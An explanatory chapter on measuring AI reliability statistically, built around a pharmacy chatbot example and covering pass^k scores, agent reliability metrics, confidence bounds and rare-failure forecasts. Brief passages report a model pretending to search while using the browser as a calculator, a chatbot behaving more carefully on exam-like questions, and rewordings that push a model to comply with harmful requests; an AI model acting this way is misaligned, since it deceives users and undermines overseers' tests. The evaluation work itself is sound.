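Testers average pass@k and pass^k over all the tasks. If a model has a 90% chance of passing a task on each independent attempt, pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four attempts passes) is 99.99%, and pass^4 (the chance that all four pass) is about 66%. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

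Pass@k fits a requirement that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run five candidate programs and keep the one that works. A pharmacy customer usually acts on the first answer and can't tell whether it is right, so pass@k would overstate how reliable the model is for that customer. If the requirement is that all k attempts succeed, the matching metric is pass^k.

To estimate these metrics, testers can run each task n times, with n larger than k, and count the passes, c. They then consider every possible choice of k runs from the n:

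pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If five of six runs pass, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain only passes, so pass^4 is one-third. Every set of four contains at least one pass, so pass@4 is 1.

The value of k should reflect how people use the system. If customers ask 2,000 questions a day and 99.9% of the answers are acceptable, the chance that every answer in a day is acceptable is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A good pass^4 score would be weak evidence of how the system performs over a full day.

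### Thirty failures in 1,000 runs

Requiring every attempt to pass also helps to show how failures are distributed. Suppose the pharmacy tests 100 questions in 10 rewordings each, with one run per rewording, and finds 30 failures in the 1,000 runs. The mean pass rate is 97% wherever the failures fall, but other results depend on the pattern:

| Result | Failures on 30 different questions | Failures fill three questions |
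|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 97% | 97% |
| Questions that pass in all 10 rewordings | 70% | 97% |
| Questions that fail in all 10 rewordings | 0% | 3% |

Other patterns fall between these two. If S is the share of questions that pass in all J rewordings, then

1 − J(1 − M) ≤ S ≤ M

If a model's mean pass rate across ten rewordings of each question is 97%, then S, the share of questions it passes in every rewording, could be as low as 70%. The mean would have to be at least 99.9% to guarantee that S is at least 99%.

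Both patterns break the pharmacy's 1% limit, but they need different fixes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that targeted fixes are possible when failures occur on a fixed set of tasks, but not when they move from run to run. The pharmacy could have pharmacists write fixed replies to the three bad questions. If the failures are scattered, it has no fixed list of questions to write replies for.

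A majority vote may reduce scattered failures. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose for a question in a random 10% of runs, the pharmacy could generate three answers and use the dose that at least two of them give. Two or more answers would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. This would not help with a question that the chatbot always gets wrong.

Splitting the variance as *Brittlebench* does would attribute about 93% of the variation to wording in the scattered pattern and none of it in the concentrated pattern. But with only one run per rewording, chance could explain all of that 93%.

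The share of questions that always pass also depends on how many versions of each question the tester tries. A chatbot that fails at random in 1% of runs would pass all 10 rewordings on about 90% of questions, but all 50 on only 61%. Two such scores are comparable only if the testers used the same number of versions and runs.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, resembles this example. Its test of rewordings used 222 questions in up to ten versions each, giving 2,131 prompts per model. Averaging over all prompts would give less weight to the questions with fewer versions, while averaging within each question first would weight all questions equally.

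Some models in that test often failed to generate an answer, so the researchers also calculated scores from only the responses with text they could assess, to separate the quality of a model's analysis from its technical faults. For the pharmacy, however, a blank reply to a customer should count as a failure.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark released on 24 November 2026, combines results from repeated attempts and changed questions into one score. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people should find easy. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

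The prompts belong to 20 categories and form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations, which differ in wording, objects or layout but follow the same logic. A variation can therefore have a different correct answer from the seed, so the families test more than perturbations that preserve meaning.

The main score is family pass^4. As Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. If the attempts are independent and p₁ to p₄ are the model's pass rates on the four prompts, the expected credit for a family is

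(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

and the score is the average over all families. The models answered each prompt six times, without web search, code or standing instructions. Under the estimator given earlier for pass^k, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 would cost that family two-thirds of its credit.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4 (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five scored 100% on the lenient version, family pass@4, which counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once. Across the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

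OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon's single-attempt score was within about two points of Astra's, but its family pass^4 score was 80.5%, the lowest of the top five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

If Astra's errors were equally likely on every answer, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is much higher, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families, much as in the pattern where 30 failures fill three questions.

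Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image and 23% miscounted objects. This is partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include an image, but the models' error rate was still at least about twice as high on image prompts as on text prompts. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

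These scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five calibration models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If all five models have the same pass rate, a question they get right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of meeting this condition, while one they get right 99.9% of the time has only a 2% chance.

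Reviewers also had to judge each seed simple and relatable, and a failure on it surprising. Such questions demonstrate a model's weaknesses well, but they are not a random sample of what people ask. Comparisons between models are sounder because all 18 answered the same questions. They could still be slightly unfair, because a new model may share mistakes with an older model from the same developer, which was used to select the questions.

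Perfect scores are not easy for people, although the exam's name suggests they should be. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Someone with that accuracy and independent errors would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The strict score measures how dependable a model is, so 92.4% does not indicate worse-than-human performance.

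The pharmacy could build similar families of questions, each with an original, a misspelt version, a reworded version and a version with a different dose. But it should draw the originals at random and keep the easy ones.

### Separate scores for agents

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by looking up a booking and then issuing a refund. Small failure rates build up over those steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a job with 23 independent steps will fail more often than it succeeds.

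Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate is not enough to describe such a system. Their group at Princeton University borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How much the outcome, the sequence of actions and the cost vary between identical runs |
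| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The evaluation covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench supplied 26 customer service tasks for a simulated airline. The agents ran each task five times under the same conditions, then again with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults injected at a probability of 20%.

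Outcome consistency uses the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at task t, written pₜ. For T tasks, the score is

(1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also contributes 1 if the agent fails every time, so an agent that never completes anything gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure reliability separately from ability, so a buyer also has to look at accuracy.

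The robustness score for each kind of change is accuracy under that change divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1. Because the score is a ratio, an agent with poor baseline accuracy can still score well. The cap adds a small downward bias, because chance drops below baseline accuracy lower the score but chance rises above it don't raise it.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording affected some much more than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rates, improved noticeably in recent models. On GAIA, however, the models did not become noticeably better at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures.

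The separate dimensions show this uneven progress, but two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors. Errors in a test set can distort some dimensions more than others. An earlier review found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. After Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because the benchmark no longer marked confident correct answers as wrong.

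### Weighting failures by severity

Most of the metrics above count a missing warning and a fatal overdose as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

If a task has several violations, only the most serious one counts. A language model judges the violations and their severity, so judge error can affect both parts of the formula.

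These weights can make very different pharmacy chatbots look equally safe, because four missing minor warnings lower the score as much as one recommended overdose. A chatbot that recommends an overdose in 1% of its answers and makes no other mistakes scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Another that leaves out a minor warning in 4% of its answers scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

The pharmacy could make an overdose count 100 times as much as a missing warning, but a developer could still offset overdoses by reducing missing warnings. Fixing missing warnings in 4% of answers would allow an overdose in one answer out of 2,500 without lowering the score. Weights suit failures that the pharmacy would be willing to trade against each other, such as a needless referral and an unclear sentence, but overdoses need their own limit.

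Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because a good average could hide rare catastrophes. They treat any decline in safety as a problem that gains elsewhere can't offset. Princeton University also recommends that testers report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside average performance.

### For and against a single number

A single score helps the pharmacy decide whether to use a chatbot, compare versions and notice a decline after an update. If the pharmacy chooses the formula before the test, the developer also can't pick the most flattering of 12 metrics afterwards.

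An average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is the mean of three scores, one of which measures performance under rewording. That score therefore counts for one-ninth of the total. If it falls from 1.0 to 0.7, which would make a chatbot unfit for many customers, the overall score falls by about 0.03. Rabanser and colleagues use equal weights by default and advise people to examine the individual metrics that matter for their application.

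Combining scores is also risky for image generators, because a model can improve on one measure without improving on others. Han and colleagues found studies in which people preferred a model's new pictures even though they matched the prompt no better than before. In other studies, training a model to maximise a score made its pictures for the same prompt more alike. In either case, a combined score could rise and hide the lack of progress in matching prompts or the loss of variety.

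The pharmacy can still reach a single decision without averaging. It can set limits for overdoses, other unacceptable answers and needless referrals, apply each one separately to typos and to rewordings, and accept only a chatbot that meets all six requirements. Good results on one requirement then can't offset bad results on another, but a good chatbot is more likely to be rejected by chance. If a good chatbot had an independent 5% chance of failing each requirement, it would have about a 26% chance of failing at least one.

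## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

The pharmacy's clause requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are unacceptable. Any chatbot can get through a short test by luck, so the length of the test depends on how much luck the pharmacy will tolerate. If the true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, one answer passes with probability 1 − p, and n answers all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The clause allows a chatbot that breaks the limit at most a 5% chance of this. Of all such chatbots, the one that fails exactly 1% of the time is the most likely to pass, so the pharmacy can set p to the limit and require

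(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the failure rate | Answers needed, with no failures | Failures at the limit, with 2,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 20 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | One every 5 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | One every 500 days |

For small p, the formula gives about 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many answers. Pharmacists could grade 299 answers in a few days, but three million would need an automated judge, whose errors may then affect the result more than chance does.

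The 95% confidence level is not the probability that a chatbot that passes meets the limit. Suppose 100 chatbots take the 299-answer test. 95 of them fail 1% of the time, which breaks the limit, and the other five fail 0.1% of the time. On average, 4.7 of the 95 and 3.7 of the five pass, so more than half of the chatbots that pass break the limit.

### Allowing a few failures

One failure in 299 answers doesn't prove that a chatbot breaks the limit, but the evidence is no longer strong enough to pass it. If the pharmacy wants to allow one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

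(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With p = 1%, this takes 473 answers. The next table continues the calculation and shows how often two good chatbots would pass.

| Failures allowed | Answers needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

In every row, a chatbot whose failure rate is at the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A chatbot with a lower failure rate is more likely to pass the longer tests than the shorter ones, but a developer who expects a rate near 0.5% needs a much longer test than these.

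The pharmacy has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 299 answers but adds 174 more to reach 473 when it sees one failure, a chatbot at the limit can pass with either no failures in the first 299 answers or one failure in all 473. This raises its chance of passing to 7.6%.

The same reasoning turns any result into a confidence bound. For x failures in n answers, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is 5%. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, method, which Chaudhary and colleagues use for their certificates. A two-sided interval also has a lower end, and it usually splits the 5% equally between the two ends. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) set out this version in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. With it, n answers without a failure give an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), so the pharmacy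 would need 368 answers without a failure instead of 299. Three failures in 1,000 answers give a two-sided interval from 0.06% to 0.87%, or a one-sided upper bound of 0.77%, so a test report should state which kind it uses.

Many published evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the measured failure rate. With no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the chatbot never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of test sets with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They contain it much less often when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a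 test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of no failures, so the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which failure rates are plausible. They find exact intervals wider than necessary. For a pass mark, though, the extra width makes a chatbot at the 1% limit less likely to pass. A one-sided Wilson bound would accept 268 answers without a failure, which such a chatbot has a 6.8% chance of producing. A Bayesian bound that treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand needs 298, almost as many as the exact method.

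### Ten versions of one question

All these numbers assume independent answers. Suppose a tester takes 50 questions, writes 10 versions of each and runs every version once. If the chatbot has the wrong maximum dose for one medicine, it will probably fail on most versions of the question about that dose, so the versions after the first few add little information.

The usual correction uses the correlation ρ between the results for two versions of the same question. It is 0 if results within a question are no more alike than results from different questions, and 1 if all versions of a question pass or fail together. With m versions of each question, N runs carry roughly as much information as

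N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 runs are worth 500 / 5.5, or about 91. Five hundred independent answers without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.6%, but 91 only put it below 3.2%, so the chatbot has not met the 1% limit. Writing 100 versions of each question instead of 10 would raise the 91 to just 99. Adding questions helps far more.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real results. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark makes many versions of a maths problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. For a small Qwen model, the correlation between results on versions of the same problem was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary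 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Programming tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Rewordings of one dosage question are probably more like versions of a maths problem than like the programming tasks.

The formula underestimated the growth in the standard deviation on the maths problems by 13–21%. It assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the draws used for comparison took a large share of the available ones, which made the scores from those draws vary less. After Qiu corrected for this, the predicted increase was 3.49-fold and the measured increase was 3.52-fold. Qiu worked out this correction only for single attempts. For pass@16, the uncorrected formula underestimated the growth by 6–22%. With 10 templates, 95% intervals widened using that formula contained the true pass@16 score only 76% of the time.

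For rare failures the formula has another weakness, because it describes the variance of an average and the pharmacy needs the chance of a perfect run. Here are two chatbots that both fail 1% of the time with ρ = 0.5:

| Where the failures are | Chance of 500 passes | Independent runs with the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of questions fail about half the time, and the rest never fail | 37% | 99 |
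| 0.5% of questions always fail, and the rest fail 0.5% of the time | 6% | 274 |

The estimate of 91 is cautious in both cases, but only if ρ is 0.5. A test without failures provides no estimate of ρ. Qiu recommends estimating it beforehand from at least 15 questions outside the test, each in several versions. Resampling whole templates within the test, a common alternative, gave overly narrow intervals when there were few templates. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with cluster-adjusted standard errors, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried.

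The pharmacy's clause avoids most of this trouble because it requires each test to use a question drawn at random and changed once. If every draw comes from the full list of 400, the answers are independent, even though some questions will come up twice.

### The listed questions or all questions like them

A result from those draws applies to the 400 listed questions, but customers also ask others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

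Suppose the pharmacy runs each of the 400 questions enough times to eliminate chance variation between runs, and finds that four always fail and the others never do. If customers ask all of them equally often, the failure rate on the list is exactly 1%. If the 400 are a random sample from a much larger log, the 95% interval for the rate over the whole log is about 0.3% to 2.5%. Further runs of the same questions can't narrow that interval. If pharmacists picked the questions by hand, the list isn't a random sample, and no formula can extend the result to other questions.

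NIST's *New Report* compares ways to estimate benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider population of questions), using data from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). It explains that a common method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so a buyer could be confident that one model did better on the test but not that it would do better on new questions.

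Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which other fields already use. In a simple version, the probability pᵢ of a correct answer to question i depends on the ability a of the language model and the difficulty dᵢ of the question:

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a − dᵢ

The analysis treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width. In the report's comparisons, this produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their results were more consistent on each table question but varied more between table questions.

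The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. NIST notes that the method includes some ways to check them, but three failures in 1,000 chatbot answers provide very little data for doing so. The result would then depend largely on the assumed bell curve, so an exact interval on independent draws is a safer way to test the chatbot against the pharmacy's 1% limit.

### Many clauses and repeated attempts

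When a chatbot must pass every clause of a requirement, the tests need no correction for wrongful passes. A chatbot that breaks any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that clause, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But each added clause makes a good chatbot more likely to fail. If the pharmacy sets six separate 1% limits and allows no failures in 299 answers for each, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% on every clause passes all six only 17% of the time. Allowing three failures in 773 answers for each clause raises that to 95%.

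The risk of wrongful passes grows when the developer can choose which results to report. If a chatbot is exactly at the limit on 20 clauses and the tests are independent, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least one, which the developer can then advertise. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the clauses, at 0.25% each, keeps the total at 5%, but each clause then needs 597 answers without a failure instead of 299.

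Retests work the same way. A chatbot whose failure rate is at the limit has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts, and with 14 attempts it is more likely to pass than not. The pharmacy could allow a single attempt, or spread the 5% over a series by giving the first attempt 2.5% and halving the share each time. The first three attempts would then need 368, 437 and 505 answers without a failure, and the total risk would stay below 5% however many attempts followed. A new test is reasonable if the developer has really repaired the chatbot, but a small change to its instructions shouldn't reset the count.

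### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For overdoses, the pharmacy might want a limit of one in a million, which takes about three million answers to test. OpenAI has run tests on nearly this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and replaced its last reply with one from a new model. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

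The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real service, so a larger sample would not have removed it and a confidence bound doesn't account for it. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, where it has about a 10% chance of occurring.

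Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test set. They estimate the probability of failure for each question, rather than recording only whether an answer failed, and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

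For example, a test of 1,000 questions might contain these first two results:

| How rare the question is | Probability of failure on it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information from Claude models of that period. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, it was too low 34% of the time. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities, whereas estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples.

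Later methods estimate those probabilities with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the altered model counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it needs access to the model's internals and can miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and regularly shift sampling effort to unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure.

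Angell and colleagues also found that a model's failure rate can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 complied was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate for another.

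They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst results on the other 70%, with good accuracy. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which probably made the forecast easier. Qiu found a similar leak in his first analysis and recommends keeping all versions of a question on the same side.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, report much worse forecasts. They used real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. The method can fail when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test but present in use. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably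 contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. Most of the prompts in the study by Jones and colleagues came from a model following one instruction per topic, so they were probably more alike than prompts typed by real users, such as the pharmacy's customers.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. In two artificial tasks, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. For now, these forecasts can help the pharmacy decide where to look for overdoses, but they have no guaranteed error rate and can't replace the three million answers.

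### Certificates based on random changes

A probabilistic certificate is a confidence bound on how a model responds to random changes. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) developed one for image generators. It estimates the share of random edits that leave the output unchanged, because nearly every large model has some damaging edit and users accept some risk. Earlier methods looked for a single damaging edit or for the smallest one.

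The program starts with a prompt such as "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass" and inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps letters in about 10% of the words. It discards edits that move the prompt's embedding too far, because an edit can change the meaning, as when "ball" becomes "bell". For each remaining edit, it generates pictures from the original and edited prompts and scores how well each picture matches the original prompt. A statistical test then checks whether the scores for the edited prompt are lower, and the edit counts as harmless if the test finds no drop.

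Because pictures are expensive to generate, the program checks the results at planned points and stops once they are clear. The calculation accounts for these early checks, unlike the pharmacy's unplanned extension from 299 to 473 answers, which raised the risk of a wrongful pass. The program also stops adding edits once it can decide, with the required confidence, whether the harmless share is above the target.

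The rule for harmless edits is the weak point, because a test that finds no drop in quality in a small batch of pictures hasn't shown that the pictures are equally good. Testing too few pictures per edit can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. An edit that ruins one picture in 50 would probably count as harmless. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of image generators, lists *ProTIP* as the only robustness study that verified a model against a target.

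For language models, *Lumos* by Chaudhary and colleagues certifies a failure rate over a specified distribution of prompts. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) also accepts a probabilistic assurance, because absolute guarantees take too much computation at this scale. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible answers to a single prompt as a tree that branches at each token. They search the tree for harmful beginnings and add up their probabilities. If a chatbot has a 0.2% chance of starting its answer with one dangerous sentence and a 0.1% chance of starting with another, its failure rate on that prompt is at least 0.3%.

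This lower bound holds even if the search was poor, so it can prove that a chatbot breaks a limit, but not that it meets one, because the search may have missed other harmful answers. The method also assumes that nothing later in an answer can make a harmful beginning safe. That is reasonable for instructions for a weapon, but a chatbot might write "Some people take four at once" and then add "which can destroy your liver", so that the whole sentence reads as a warning.

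A certificate can also cover the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds how often a judge is wrong, as long as the model's parameters, sampling method, standing instructions and distribution of prompts stay the same. If a pharmacy certifies its judge on clean questions, the certificate therefore doesn't cover misspelt ones.

### Formal proof and deliberate attacks

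A formal proof covers every permitted input and involves no sampling. Formal methods, for which the standard ISO/IEC 24029 sets out a methodology, work for some smaller neural networks. Nazeri and colleagues give three reasons why existing ones don't carry over to language models: the inputs and outputs are enormous, the answers are random, and the harmful ones may have tiny probabilities. The guarantees differ as follows, assuming that the oracle's verdicts are correct:

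| Method | What it guarantees | Over which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *ProTIP* | With stated confidence, at least a set share of edits cause no detected drop in the match between picture and prompt | Random typos in one prompt |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | With stated confidence, the failure rate lies in an interval | Prompts drawn from a written distribution |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The failure rate is at least a calculated value | One exact prompt |
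| *BEAVER* | The failure rate lies between two calculated values | One exact prompt |
| Formal proof for a classifier | The label never changes | Every input in a stated region |

When the list of inputs is short, testing all of them can prove that the system meets the requirement for those inputs. If the pharmacy uses temperature zero and deterministic software, each question always gets the same answer, so 55 runs cover every swap of neighbouring characters in the earlier paracetamol question.

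A bound on the failure rate under random changes does not limit an attacker. A question with 40 letters has 487,500 versions in which exactly two letters are replaced by others. If a test shows that fewer than 1% of these versions fail, up to 4,874 of them may still fail every time. A customer who types a version at random will rarely hit one of these, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse it.

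Suppose no version is more than k times as common in real use as in the test. Then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in the test

If customers make some typos twice as often as they appear in the test, k is 2, and a 1% bound becomes 2%. An attacker who always sends the same version makes it 487,500 times as common as in the test. This raises the bound far above 100%, so it no longer limits the failure rate. Even a test showing a failure rate below one in a million rules out a successful attack only if the list has at most a million equally likely versions, because a single failing version would then make the rate at least one in a million.

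## When a passing score does not mean the requirement is met

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives acceptable answers to 299 misspelt questions in a row. The pharmacy can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on questions drawn and graded the same way. It needs four more premises to conclude that its customers will get safe advice when they make typos. A larger sample doesn't make any of those premises more likely to be true.

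| Premise | How the chatbot could pass although the premise is false |
|---|---|
| The test measures the stated property | The typos fall in words that don't affect the answer, such as "please" |
| The questions represent what customers ask | Customers send long, rambling messages, and the test questions are one sentence each |
| Nobody has fitted the chatbot to the questions | The developer trained it on the test questions and their answers |
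| The chatbot behaves in testing as it does in use | It is more careful with questions that look like an exam |

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Robustness can't be observed directly either, so testers have to infer it from a model's answers.

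In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how well researchers handle this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a team of 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
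| The scoring relies at least partly on exact match | 81.3% |
| The paper reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions of what the benchmarks measure (47.8%) were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so two benchmarks with the same label may measure different things. Many scores also depend on skills the benchmark isn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, such as JSON, which can be hard for a model to produce. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and allowing retries for format errors. These steps would have helped separate formatting errors from wrong answers in *Brittlebench*, where the scoring program accepted only a letter inside an answer tag.

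The review covers what papers report, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper never defends it. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement. The review does not include benchmarks that companies release outside the conferences.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings from benchmarks that measure the same property should agree, and should agree more closely than rankings from benchmarks that measure different properties. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had problems with answer formats.

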